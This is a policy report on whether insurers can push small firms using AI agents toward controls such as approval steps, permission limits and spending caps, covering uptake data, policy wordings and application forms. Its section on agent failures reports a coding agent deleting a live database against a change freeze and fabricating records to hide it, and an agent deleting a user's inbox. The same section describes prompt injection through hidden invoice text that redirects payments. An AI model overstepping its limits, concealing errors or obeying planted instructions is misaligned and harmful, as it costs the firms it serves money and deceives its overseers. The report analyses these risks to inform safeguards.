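# Whether insurers could drive safety controls at small firms that use AI agents

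## AI agents in small firms, and how an insurer can influence them

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions with little human involvement, using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent can, for example, read a supplier's invoice, match it to the order and send the payment, whereas a chatbot might only draft a reply to the supplier. Small firms have begun to use agents for this kind of work. Most of them use an agent built by others, which they rent from a software vendor, and have nobody on staff whose job is to make it safe. This report calls such firms small deployers.

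An insurer that covers a small firm using AI agents pays for some of the firm's losses, so it has a financial reason to reduce them. Many people hoped the same incentive would improve cybersecurity without a regulator having to visit every business. They expected insurers to ask about backups and passwords, charge careless firms more and refuse to cover the worst. The measures an insurer would ask for are called controls. A control is anything that makes a loss less likely or smaller, such as a second login step or a rule that a person approves each payment.

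### How many small firms use agents, and who looks after them

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who runs the survey and how. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI in the months from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was under 20% among firms with four or fewer employees. Use did not change significantly over the period among firms with fewer than 20 employees, while it grew among larger firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in its survey *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that 66% of small businesses use AI. The ONS, the UK statistics office, says such gaps arise partly because surveys that ask senior executives whether their firm uses any AI produce much higher figures than surveys that count direct use. It estimated that 28% of UK firms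 with up to nine employees used AI in June 2026, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) drew on 3,503 telephone interviews with UK businesses. According to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, it found that use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%.

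These figures count AI of any kind, including chatbots that employees use to polish letters, which are not agents. There is less data on agents alone, and it comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest. In the previous wave of the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, in 2025, 7% of AI-using firms used agentic AI, which works out to about 1% of all firms. Bluehost, a web host that sells AI tools to small businesses, found that 79% of small-business owners had heard of AI agents and 16% had deployed one.

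TechInformed's *SMBs test AI agents before ROI is proven, Upwork finds* describes a 2026 survey by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, of 195 leaders of American firms with 10 to 99 employees. Of these, 41% were piloting agents for decision support, 34% for automating workflows and 34% for planning tasks across several systems. Some 62% were very or extremely confident about handing agents high-stakes tasks. Only 69% were as confident that their own leadership team agreed on what an AI agent is, so some of the pilots may well be of chatbots. AI use also tends to be narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on American firms of all sizes, reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take them over. A reasonable guess is that true agents run in well under a fifth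 of small firms, though the share is probably rising.

The person most responsible for cybersecurity at a small firm usually has another job. The British government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that in micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, 3% of these people held an IT role and most were owners, chief executives or other senior managers. In small businesses, those with 10 to 49 employees, the most common title was general office manager. Among businesses of all sizes that used AI or were considering it, 24% had some practice for managing its security risks, and 31% had no plans for one.

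Lagonsin (2026), in *SMBs adopt AI faster than they secure it, Sage says*, reports a study in which 84% of micro businesses were unprepared for AI-related threats or only getting started. The study is weak evidence about how firms govern their own agents, because the threats it covers include criminals' use of AI for phishing and deepfakes, and because Sage, which sells accounting software to small firms, paid for it. Larger companies also have trouble governing agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a Deloitte survey in which one business in five had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, all of whom would gain from a larger market for AI cover.

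### A bookkeeping firm and its agent

A hypothetical ten-person bookkeeping firm subscribes to an AI agent, which the office manager set up in an afternoon. The agent pays clients' bills once a member of staff has approved them, and prepares tax returns for a bookkeeper to check and file. To do this, it needs access to the firm's email and ledgers, and a connection to the bank.

The firm has some control over whether this goes well. The office manager can restrict the agent's permissions so that it can read the ledger but not delete from it. The firm can require a second person to approve payments above a certain sum or to any new bank account. It can also cap the agent's usage fees and total daily payments, and log each action. The firm chose the vendor and could switch to another.

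The firm has no control over the rest. One of a handful of AI companies trained the model. The vendor wrote the agent's standing instructions, decided how it treats the text inside an attached invoice, and can swap in a new version of the model without asking the firm. By Trout and colleagues' figures, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so two rival bookkeeping agents may well run on the same model, and changing vendor may help less than a firm expects. Small firms also rarely examine their suppliers. DSIT and the Home Office found that 12% of micro and 22% of small businesses had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized business told the interviewers that it bought a customer database even after pointing out that the product did not support multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides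 the password.

This division limits what an insurer can sensibly ask of a small firm. The bookkeeping firm can add an approval step within days, but it is the wrong party to ask for a more reliable model.

### Four ways an agent causes a loss

A firm is generally liable for its AI agent's errors. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. The vendor may share liability. In 2024 a California court allowed a discrimination case over hiring software to proceed against Workday, which sells the software, on the basis that both vendor and employer could be liable. An agent can cause either what insurers call third-party loss, which is liability to others, or first-party loss, which is damage to the firm's own money, data or operations.

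The most familiar cause is unreliable output. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. At the bookkeeping firm, an agent might claim a deduction that tax law does not allow and repeat it in forty returns before anyone notices. A bookkeeper's check catches this only if the bookkeeper actually reads the return. Using a second agent to check the first costs less but gives weaker assurance. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents were hit by the same scam. Each correctly judged it to be fake, but they then agreed with each other without verifying anything and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw.

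An agent may also act against its instructions. A coding agent made by Replit, a service for building software, had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Li gives the example of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, whose inbox the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted. Instructions are therefore a poor control. Limiting an agent's permissions works better, because an agent without permission to delete a firm's ledger cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

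Outsiders can manipulate an agent through the material it reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and the agent carries them out as though they came from its owner. A fraudster could send the bookkeeping firm an invoice with white text on a white background that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Li describes how Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans only watch, left a database key exposed in its page code in early 2026. Anyone who found the key could rewrite posts that thousands of agents were reading and acting on. The security company Wiz found the flaw, and there is no recorded theft from it. Attackers did cause damage by a related route, malicious add-ons. By February reviewers had found 341 of them in a marketplace for OpenClaw, and they had compromised over 9,000 installations.

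Agents can also run up usage costs unchecked. Vendors often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so an agent that spends a weekend retrying a broken bank connection keeps adding to the bill. Documented cases are hard to find, and Trout and colleagues omit this kind of loss from their table of agent failures. A spending cap prevents most of it. Insurance may not cover it at all, since a fee the firm agreed to pay looks more like a business expense than an accident.

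These cases involve an airline, software developers and enthusiasts, and none comes from a firm like the bookkeeper's. They show that these failures happen, but not how often a small firm should expect one.

### The life of a policy

The bookkeeping firm will probably reach an insurer through a broker, who acts for the buyer, takes the application to several insurers and usually earns a commission on the sale. On the application, the firm describes its turnover, its work, its past losses and some of its controls. Each insurer then underwrites the application, which means deciding whether to cover the firm, on what terms and at what price. Suppose one insurer quotes a premium of $3,000 a year for cover up to $250,000, with a deductible of $5,000, which is the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. Four months after the firm buys the policy, its AI agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster.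 If the policy covers the loss, the insurer pays $35,000.

Many insurance policies do not mention AI. Any cover they give for an agent's mistakes is called silent cover, and the insurer and the firm may discover only after a loss that they read the wording differently. Insurers can instead exclude AI losses or cover them expressly, which is called affirmative cover and which a few insurers have begun to sell. Trout and colleagues write that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover. An insurer providing silent cover has collected no premium for the risk and has probably asked no questions about it.

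After a loss, the firm notifies the insurer, and a claims adjuster works out what happened, whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. This can be difficult when an agent was involved. Li notes that agents leave a limited audit trail and that the same agent may behave differently on another day, so the adjuster depends on logs that the firm must have switched on before the loss.

Most policies run for a year. At renewal the insurer can ask new questions, change the price, or decline to renew. It watches its loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. An insurer that collects $3 million in premiums from a thousand bookkeepers and pays out $1.8 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. How hard it can press a customer depends on its competitors. A firm that refuses a condition may find no other insurer in a hard market, when cover is scarce and expensive, but its broker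 will quickly find one in a soft market, when cover is plentiful and cheap.

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. Reinsurers worry particularly about accumulation risk, the chance that a single cause, such as a faulty update at one of the three big model providers, will produce losses at many insured firms at once. A reinsurer doesn't deal directly with those firms, but it can make its coverage of an insurer depend on what that insurer requires of its customers.

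An insurer thus has several occasions to affect what the firm does:

- Before the sale, a question on the form may alert the office manager to a missing approval step. The insurer can go further and make the step a minimum control, one it requires before it will sell or renew a policy, or charge less to firms that have it.
- During the year it can run an outside scan, an automated check of the firm's internet-facing systems, or arrange to receive telemetry, which is usage and activity data sent automatically from the agent or its provider. It can also just give advice.
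- After a loss it can send in specialists and insist on repairs. Trout and colleagues want insurers to make a structured forensic report a condition of settling any major claim, so that each loss improves the next year's questions.

The broker can strengthen the insurer's influence by explaining to the firm how to put a control in place, or weaken it by finding an insurer that does not ask for the control.

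### Careful firms, and firms made careful

Insured firms may have better controls than uninsured ones even if insurers have changed nothing, because careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. For example, 40 of 100 bookkeeping firms might already require a person to approve each payment. If 30 of those 40 firms buy insurance, and 10 of the other 60 do, then 75% of insured firms have the control, compared with only 17% of uninsured firms. An insurer that rejects careless applicants produces the same pattern and also lowers its loss ratio. This selection benefits the insurer, but it improves safety only if firms that were rejected, or that fear rejection, improve their controls to get coverage.

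Interviews by DSIT and the Home Office about Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security controls, give some evidence of both processes. One charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate, and that holding it was a sign of taking things seriously, which is how selection works. Another charity, in education, was considering the stricter version because insurers increasingly ask for it, and called it "a means to an end". Insurance changed, or nearly changed, what this charity did, but that doesn't show the certificate would have prevented any losses. The charity had never found the basic standard very useful.

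Evidence that insurance makes firms careful would have to show a change in their controls or losses that would not have happened without the insurance. Following the same firms before and after they buy cover, alongside similar firms that do not buy it, is better than comparing the two groups at one moment. Studying a change that the firms did not influence is better still, such as an insurer introducing a requirement on a fixed date for some customers and not for others. The best evidence would come from an insurer offering a discount to firms chosen at random.

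Losses at insured and uninsured firms are hard to compare. An insured firm has a reason to report an incident that an uninsured one would absorb without reporting, so insurance can appear to raise the number of incidents. Adverse selection, the tendency of riskier firms to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones, distorts the comparison in the same direction. Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss, also raises the count at insured firms, but it is a real effect of insurance and should be included in the comparison.

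Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Between the 2024/2025 survey and the next, the share of UK micro businesses that required two-factor authentication, the most common form of MFA, rose from 35% to 43%, while the share of all businesses with some form of cyber insurance rose only from 45% to 47%. Insurers may have pressed their existing customers to require it, software vendors may have turned it on by default, or owners may have read about a bad attack in the news. These figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

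## Which small firms insurers can reach

An insurer can question a firm or require anything of it only once the firm applies for cover. Few small firms have yet had the chance to buy insurance made for AI agents, so cyber insurance is the best guide to how many small firms insurers might reach.

### How many small firms have cyber insurance

In a survey that DSIT and the Home Office ran in late 2025, 47% of British businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, as did 55% of small businesses. Most of the insured firms had this cover only as part of a wider business policy, such as one that also insures the office and its contents.

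| Size of business | Cyber cover within a wider policy | Stand-alone cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 37% | 8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 40% | 15% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 36% | 24% |
| Large (250 or more) | 22% | 32% |

An insurer that adds a small amount of cyber cover to an office policy collects little premium for it, so it has little reason to check how the firm handles passwords or payments. An insurer that sells a stand-alone cyber policy has more at stake. If insurers mostly examine the security of firms that buy stand-alone policies, they examine roughly one in twelve micro businesses and one in seven small businesses.

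DSIT and the Home Office surveyed the person most responsible for cybersecurity at each firm, and 22% of businesses still could not say whether they had any cyber insurance.

It is hard to tell whether insurance uptake among small businesses is rising. The previous edition, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), reported a jump from 49% to 62% in a year, but the newest figure is 55%. Much of this movement may be noise, because only 241 small businesses answered the insurance question in the latest round, giving a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Among businesses of all sizes, the insured share has changed little.

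The UK government's *Insuring Resilience* (2025) gives a higher figure, 65%, but this is not a good estimate of uptake. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, sent a long questionnaire about cyber insurance to 9,000 small and medium-sized firms on its contact list, and 104 replied. Firms that already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. The replies are more useful as evidence of why firms buy cyber insurance.

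All these figures are British, whereas most of the AI policies described below are for sale in the United States, where uptake may differ.

### Why firms buy, and why they don't

Lack of awareness is a bigger obstacle than price. When DSIT and the Home Office asked 267 uninsured businesses for their reasons, 39% said they were not aware of cyber insurance, 34% said it was not a budget priority, and 27% said their leadership was not interested. Only 19% said it was too expensive, and 13% saw no need for it.

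Cost mattered more in the Grant Thornton survey, but it included only 36 uninsured firms. Thirteen of them said cover was too expensive, eleven blamed unclear or limited advice from brokers, and ten thought cover was unnecessary. Only three said they did not meet the insurer's requirements. If these answers are typical, insurers turn away few firms for weak security, because most firms without cover never apply.

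A small-business owner who ignores cyber insurance may be acting reasonably. Among micro and small businesses that had a breach or attack, the typical cost of the worst one was nothing, and only one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. Since 42% of micro businesses had a breach or attack in the year, about 2% of all micro businesses had a loss of that size. A policy with a £5,000 deductible would have paid nothing to most businesses that had a breach or attack. However, DSIT and the Home Office warn that a survey of this size captures extreme losses poorly, which matters because those losses are the main reason to buy insurance.

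Average costs are much higher in insurance claims data than in the British survey. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) uses claims from the United States, Canada and the UK, in which the average incident at a small or medium-sized firm costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Payouts cover nearly 70% of that cost. The average is higher because firms claim only for serious incidents, and because "small" can include quite large companies in this literature. In one survey the paper cites, the smallest category includes companies with up to $250 million in annual revenue. The paper's publisher, the Geneva Association, is a body of insurance company chief executives and has an interest in showing that cyber insurance pays.

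Even so, a payout of 70% is substantial. Across firms of all sizes, about 52% of the money paid out goes on specialists such as privacy lawyers, forensic investigators and public relations advisers. A firm without IT staff may value their help more than the cash. One interviewee in the British survey, the only person handling cybersecurity at a medium-sized wholesaler, said the firm had bought cover mainly to get professional advice.

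Other firms buy insurance because a customer's contract requires it. Pain and Romanosky note that such clauses are common in contracts with vendors, and that some companies go without cover when no clause requires it. A contract can bring in a firm that would not otherwise have considered insurance, but that firm mostly wants a certificate to show its customer, and may pick the insurer that asks the least of it. Contracts also miss firms whose customers are small. A bookkeeper for cafés and plumbers, for example, is unlikely to have a client whose contract requires insurance.

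Firms also seek insurance after security problems. Pain and Romanosky include an analysis by Dingchen Ning, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, of American firms in the records of one of the largest insurance brokers. Firms that intended to apply for cover were more likely to have suffered an incident or a fall in their external security score. This adverse selection worsens an insurer's loss ratio, but it has an advantage for safety because the applicants include some of the firms that most need to improve. The broker's clients were probably larger than the firms considered here, though, and small firms may react differently.

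Which small firms insurers can reach also depends much on brokers. Of the 68 insured firms in the Grant Thornton survey, 76% had taken advice from a broker. But only 8% of all respondents found the information from insurers and brokers very clear. Most of the insurers and brokers the researchers interviewed thought that brokers spend too little time explaining what the insurance is good for. One interviewee complained that brokers put more effort into driving down the price of existing deals than into finding new customers.

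Insurers can reach more small firms by making cover easier to buy. Howden, a large broker, offers online quotes that require only four pieces of information from a firm, and several insurers bundle cover with software or IT services. A short form wins more customers but leaves out questions that might prompt a firm to add a control. Howden makes up for some of the missing answers with data it gathers remotely, but those data show little about how a firm uses an agent.

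### What existing policies do about AI

A small firm that already has insurance may have cover for its AI agent, or may have lost it, without knowing. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that silent cover was still the norm in September 2026. Insurers may not know what they have promised either. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who says insurers only form a view of what a policy was meant to cover as unusual claims come in.

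The bookkeeping firm from the previous section might have three policies, and its agent could cause a loss under any of them:

- General liability insurance pays for injuries, damage to property and certain wrongs in advertising. An agent that keeps books will seldom cause any of these.
- Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when mistakes in the firm's work cost its clients money. Forty wrong tax returns would normally belong here.
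- Cyber insurance pays for break-ins and data leaks, and sometimes for payments that a fraudster obtains by deception. If the agent pays the wrong supplier by its own mistake, the insurer may reply that nobody attacked anything.

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay for an AI agent's mistake, such as a wrong tax return, because its wording concerns the mistake regardless of which tool made it. Klaimee, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, says that neither cyber nor professional liability insurance will cover an agent's failures, but this is overstated, and Klaimee has a commercial interest in the claim.

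Insurers have begun to end their policies' silence on AI by excluding it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. ISO, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, wrote the exclusions. Insurers choose whether to use them, and some write their own. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, told brokers in November that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients had not checked. AgentInsured, an anonymous website about AI insurance and so a weak source, lists AIG, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Chubb as filing exclusions. Filing an exclusion means submitting its wording to state regulators, and does not mean that every customer's policy will contain it.

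The exclusion matters more to the bookkeeper in the professional liability policy, where it could remove cover for the firm's main work if the wording applies to any tax return that an AI agent helped to prepare. In the general liability policy, it removes cover that the firm would rarely have used for its agent.

### Cowbell's policy for small businesses

In April 2026 Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, introduced affirmative AI cover in the United States for organisations with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. Smaller customers stayed on an earlier product. In November it announced a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Firms can buy this policy only from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), although some reports described the announcement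 as a launch.

The policy pays when there has been an "AI Incident". The definition includes cases in which an AI tool:

- goes beyond its authorised scope, or acts without a required approval
- fails to stay within established controls
- produces inaccurate or unsafe output
- exposes data without authorisation
- falls to manipulation by an outsider
- behaves unstably, or drifts away from its earlier performance
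- discriminates unlawfully.

The cover applies even if no one has broken into the firm's systems, which removes the main doubt about an ordinary cyber policy. The list includes all four ways an agent can cause a loss described in the previous section. The insured firm's own losses fall under five headings, which the table illustrates with examples for the hypothetical bookkeeper.

| Heading | What Cowbell may pay for | Example at the bookkeeping firm |
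|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Investigating, containing the damage, isolating the tool, preserving evidence | A specialist works out why the agent changed a supplier's bank details |
| Output correction | Correcting or withdrawing wrong output and telling those who received it | The firm recalls forty tax returns and writes to the clients |
| Direct transaction loss | Money the firm cannot recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures | A fraudster has emptied the account that received $40,000 |
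| Runaway cost | Unauthorised usage charges from loops, escalating tasks or failed spending limits | The agent retries a broken bank connection all weekend |
| LLMjacking | Usage charges that outsiders run up with stolen credentials | A thief uses the firm's access key to run another business |

Runaway cost is the most unusual of these, given the doubt about whether usage bills are insurable at all.

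Cowbell may also pay for legal defence, settlements and damages when others make claims against the firm, and for regulatory proceedings and some fines where the law allows. Insurance Journal lists liability claims for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. A claim from a client who lost money through a wrong tax return fits none of these categories, but Cowbell gives that case as one of its own examples. The full policy wording presumably covers more than the list, though a bookkeeper would want to see that cover in writing.

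*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives three examples from Cowbell, which are illustrations rather than claims it has paid. In the first, an accounts payable agent misreads which invoices are approved and releases payments with no human sign-off, including duplicates and payments for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes into liquidation, and the firm can't get all its money back. In the second, an agent that prepares quotes gets into a loop, launches more and more agents and sends customers wrong prices, and charges mount because spending controls are weak. In the third, a bookkeeping agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review. The clients owe penalties and interest, demand repayment and sue.

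Cowbell presents all three examples as the kind of incident its policy is for. A human check or a spending cap would have prevented most of the damage in each, so Cowbell evidently does not expect every customer to have such controls.

But the definition of an incident gives firms a reason to set limits. An agent can exceed its authorised scope only if someone has set one, and can act without a required approval only if the firm required one. Suppose the bookkeeper told its agent to pay any invoice that looked genuine, and the agent paid a real supplier twice. The firm could argue that this was inaccurate output, but it would have more trouble showing an unapproved action or a failed control, which the heading for lost money requires. A firm with a written payment limit and a log of every action would have an easier claim. How much this matters will depend on the wording and how Cowbell's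 claims staff read it.

Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers, who deal only with other brokers. The bookkeeper's own broker must therefore know that the product exists, think that the firm needs it and approach a wholesaler. The policy will also be non-admitted, which means that state regulators do not review its wording or prices. This lets an insurer bring out an unfamiliar product quickly and change it as claims arrive. But the state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails generally do not cover non-admitted policies.

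When a firm applies, Cowbell will assess how the firm monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them, partly through data connections to tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal reports a price or a maximum payout, and the price will strongly affect whether a ten-person firm applies.

### Other cover on the market

HSB, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re, brought out AI liability insurance for small American businesses earlier, in March 2026. AgentInsured describes it as covering bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that result from the use of AI, and says that HSB distributes it through partner insurers. General liability insurance covers the same kinds of loss, so HSB's product seems designed to cover losses that the standard exclusions remove. As described, it would help a shop whose chatbot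 gives dangerous advice about a product, but it would not cover the bookkeeper's lost $40,000 or the penalties on its clients' tax returns.

HSB's sales channel may reach very small firms better than Cowbell's. A partner insurer can offer the cover when a shop renews its ordinary business policy, so the shop doesn't have to look for AI insurance. But because the cover is offered with an ordinary renewal, the insurer may ask little about the shop's AI.

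Coalition, another cyber insurer, has taken a similar route with its existing customers. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported on 2 December that Coalition had announced endorsements, or policy amendments, to expand its cover for AI losses and make it explicit. A customer that gets AI cover this way already has an insurer that can ask about AI agents at the next renewal.

Several start-ups also want to insure AI. Two established insurers, Chaucer and Axis Capital, back Armilla, according to *Future Proof The Authority Stack* from InsureYourAgent, another anonymous site. Testudo sells AI liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits and a standard called AIUC-1, according to Fortune (2025). Harbor, a San Francisco company, has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the risk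 that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Some of this is of little direct use to a small deployer. Klaimee promises the paperwork that large companies require from their suppliers, which suggests that its main customers are firms that sell agents. AI insurance helps those firms win contracts, much as cyber insurance does for other vendors, but the bookkeeper has no such contract to win.

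Sales to small firms are probably low so far. Cowbell's policy is not yet available, and Coalition announced its endorsements only this month. Snape (2026) interviewed Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, for *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*. Kessler thinks businesses recognise the risk, but that it is harder to get them to discuss how much they could lose and what they would spend to insure it. His doubts about demand are more credible than an optimistic launch announcement because he sells insurance himself.

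### Whether exclusions lead firms to buy cover

In theory, exclusions could push firms to improve their controls on AI agents, which silent cover cannot do. A firm that loses its cover for AI losses would look for a replacement, and the new insurer would ask about approvals, permissions and logs before agreeing to sell it. This would improve the firm's controls only if the firm notices the exclusion, cares enough to pay for separate cover, finds an insurer willing to sell it, and then adds a control it did not already have to meet the insurer's requirements.

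Many firms will probably not notice an AI exclusion. About one in five British businesses cannot say whether it has cyber insurance, and an exclusion is easier to miss because it may be only a page in the renewal papers. Lucas also warns that most clients haven't checked, though the warning comes from a trade magazine for brokers, who earn commission on any cover sold to fill the gap. The smallest firms are especially likely to miss an exclusion, because over 80% of micro businesses with cyber cover have it as part of a wider policy. An owner is less likely to search that policy for a line about AI than someone who chose a dedicated cyber policy.

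Some evidence suggests that AI leads small firms to buy insurance. Cowbell's *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance* cites a report by GlobalData, a market research company, in which more than one in three small and medium-sized firms named AI as a major factor in their decision to buy insurance. Only 30% named a cyber incident of their own. But the firms may have been thinking of criminals' use of AI, such as cloning a voice to request a payment, which can worry a firm that has no agents. The figure also leaves out firms that read about AI and didn't buy insurance.

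The history of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect small firms to buy AI cover quickly. Pain and Romanosky date its emergence to the mid-to-late 1990s, and after almost thirty years of publicity about hacking, 8% of British micro businesses have a stand-alone policy. AI cover might spread faster if a few well-known losses frighten owners, as Kessler's remark implies, or if customers start requiring it in contracts.

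An exclusion affects a firm differently depending on whether the firm knows about it. If the bookkeeping firm knows it would bear the full loss from an agent's mistake, it has a strong reason to add an approval step, even if it never buys AI insurance. If it wrongly believes its professional liability policy would pay, moral hazard may lead it to take as little care as an insured firm, even though it has no cover for the loss and no insurer is asking about its controls.

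*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises concerns about what society loses when insurers withdraw. It describes a virtuous circle in which companies adopt safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards become cheaper and more standard, and more firms can then use the technology safely. This is a fair account of what insurance might do, but silent cover hardly did it, because insurers seldom asked about AI when they provided it. Small firms that lose silent cover lose a possible payout, which can be serious, but very little pressure to be careful.

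Adding express AI cover to firms' existing policies looks more promising than excluding AI and waiting for firms to come back for cover. It does not depend on the owner reading the small print, and it gives the insurer a reason to ask about agents at renewal. Coalition's endorsements work this way, but they can reach only firms that already buy cyber insurance from Coalition. Far more small firms get their cyber cover as part of a general business policy. To reach them, the insurers that sell those policies would also have to ask about AI agents, and the premium may barely cover the cost of reviewing the answers.

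## What application questionnaires ask, and whether the answers are true

To find out how a small firm protects itself, an insurer usually asks it to fill in a form. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine UK underwriters. Eight used such forms and seven telephoned applicants, but only three used external audits and one audited applicants on site. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, point out that a small firm's premium rarely justifies further checks, so the insurer may underwrite based on the form alone.

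### What the forms ask and leave out

*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared the questions in 24 forms, written by British and American insurers and brokers between 2008 and 2016, with two standard lists of security controls. According to Adriko and Nurse's summary, insurers concentrated on controls against losses they would have to pay for, such as malware protection, backups and encryption. They asked less about whether a firm kept a list of its hardware and software, or had changed unsafe settings. Some questions set low standards. For example, one form asked about passwords of at least seven characters, while one of the two lists called for more than 14.

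Adriko and Nurse did a similar exercise with 68 later forms, from 2016 to 2023, of which 29 were British, 26 American and 13 Australian. The average form had 26 questions about security. A few had fewer than five, and one had 168. The most suitable yardstick for a small firm is Cyber Essentials, the basic British certificate, because it has only five parts:

| Part of Cyber Essentials | Forms with at least one question on it |
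|---|---|
| Firewalls | 84% |
| Malware protection | 79% |
| Software updates | 74% |
| Secure settings | 69% |
| Control of user access | 60% |

These figures are generous, since a single question was enough to count. The forms did worse against the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the American standards agency. About 96% had no question on recovering from an incident, and over 80% had none on responding to one. Many forms had questions about backups, which the framework counts as protection, but most didn't include any about plans for using them, including who may shut a system down or who tells the customers. Adriko and Nurse suggest that insurers may see less need to ask because they often supply specialists after an incident, though these specialists can help a small firm only once it has noticed the problem and called.

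The forms are an imperfect guide even to what insurers care about. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, studied nine British insurers and found mismatches between how much underwriters valued an area of security and how much their forms covered it. Both studies of forms also relied on web searches, so they missed forms that insurers kept private and anything underwriters asked by telephone.

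### Forms for small firms

Some insurers and brokers have a separate form for small firms. AustBrokers, an Australian broker, used one form for small and medium-sized businesses and another for corporate clients. Adriko and Nurse's averages combine small-firm and large-firm forms, so they don't show how much shorter the small-firm forms are. In an extreme case, Howden asks for only four pieces of information to give an online quote.

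A short form with explanations suits an owner with no technical staff. Adriko and Nurse found some forms that defined their security terms and one that linked to Cyber Essentials. But the form with the link also asked for the make and model of the firewall and the version of the anti-virus software. The owner of a ten-person firm is unlikely to know these details, and they would be useful to a criminal who broke into the insurer's files.

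A better short form would ask fewer but more exact questions. In October 2026 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, published a proposal with separate sets of questions for small, medium and large applicants. According to *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026), the set for small firms asks which accounts need MFA and which methods the firm allows. It also asks whether a second person approves changes to payment details, and whether someone confirms them through a separate channel, such as by phone. The group worked with Yubico, which sells the hardware keys that the proposal favours. But firms can do the payment checks without buying a key, and the checks would help against a fake invoice whether a person or an AI agent read it.

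### How an honest yes can be wrong

Firms that answer yes to a question about multi-factor authentication (MFA) can mean quite different things by it. Marsh, a large insurance broker, reports that between 90% and 100% of organisations now answer yes on its self-assessment, while in the British government's survey, 43% of micro businesses required two-factor authentication. The gap doesn't prove that anyone answered falsely, because Marsh's clients are probably larger and insurers have pressed applicants to adopt MFA.

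Hinton describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and still lost £150,000. It allowed codes sent by text message, and an attacker intercepted the login, took over the finance chief's account and sent fraudulent transfers. The manufacturer could truthfully have answered yes to the standard question about MFA. Travelers, the insurer that reported the case, also blamed the lack of a separate check on payments.

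The owner of the hypothetical bookkeeping firm might make a different mistake. She types a code from her phone whenever she opens her email, so she answers yes. She doesn't know that the tax software accepts a password alone, or that a former employee's account still works. The firm's AI agent connects to the mailbox with a stored access key, without a code. An insurer might read her answer as covering every account, though she was thinking only of her own email login.

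Poor wording creates other errors. Adriko and Nurse quote a form that asks whether the applicant applies updates "regularly" without defining the word. They also describe a question about monthly updates that a firm updating every fortnight could answer with a no. Most questions ask whether a control exists rather than whether it works.

### Whether filling in a form changes anything

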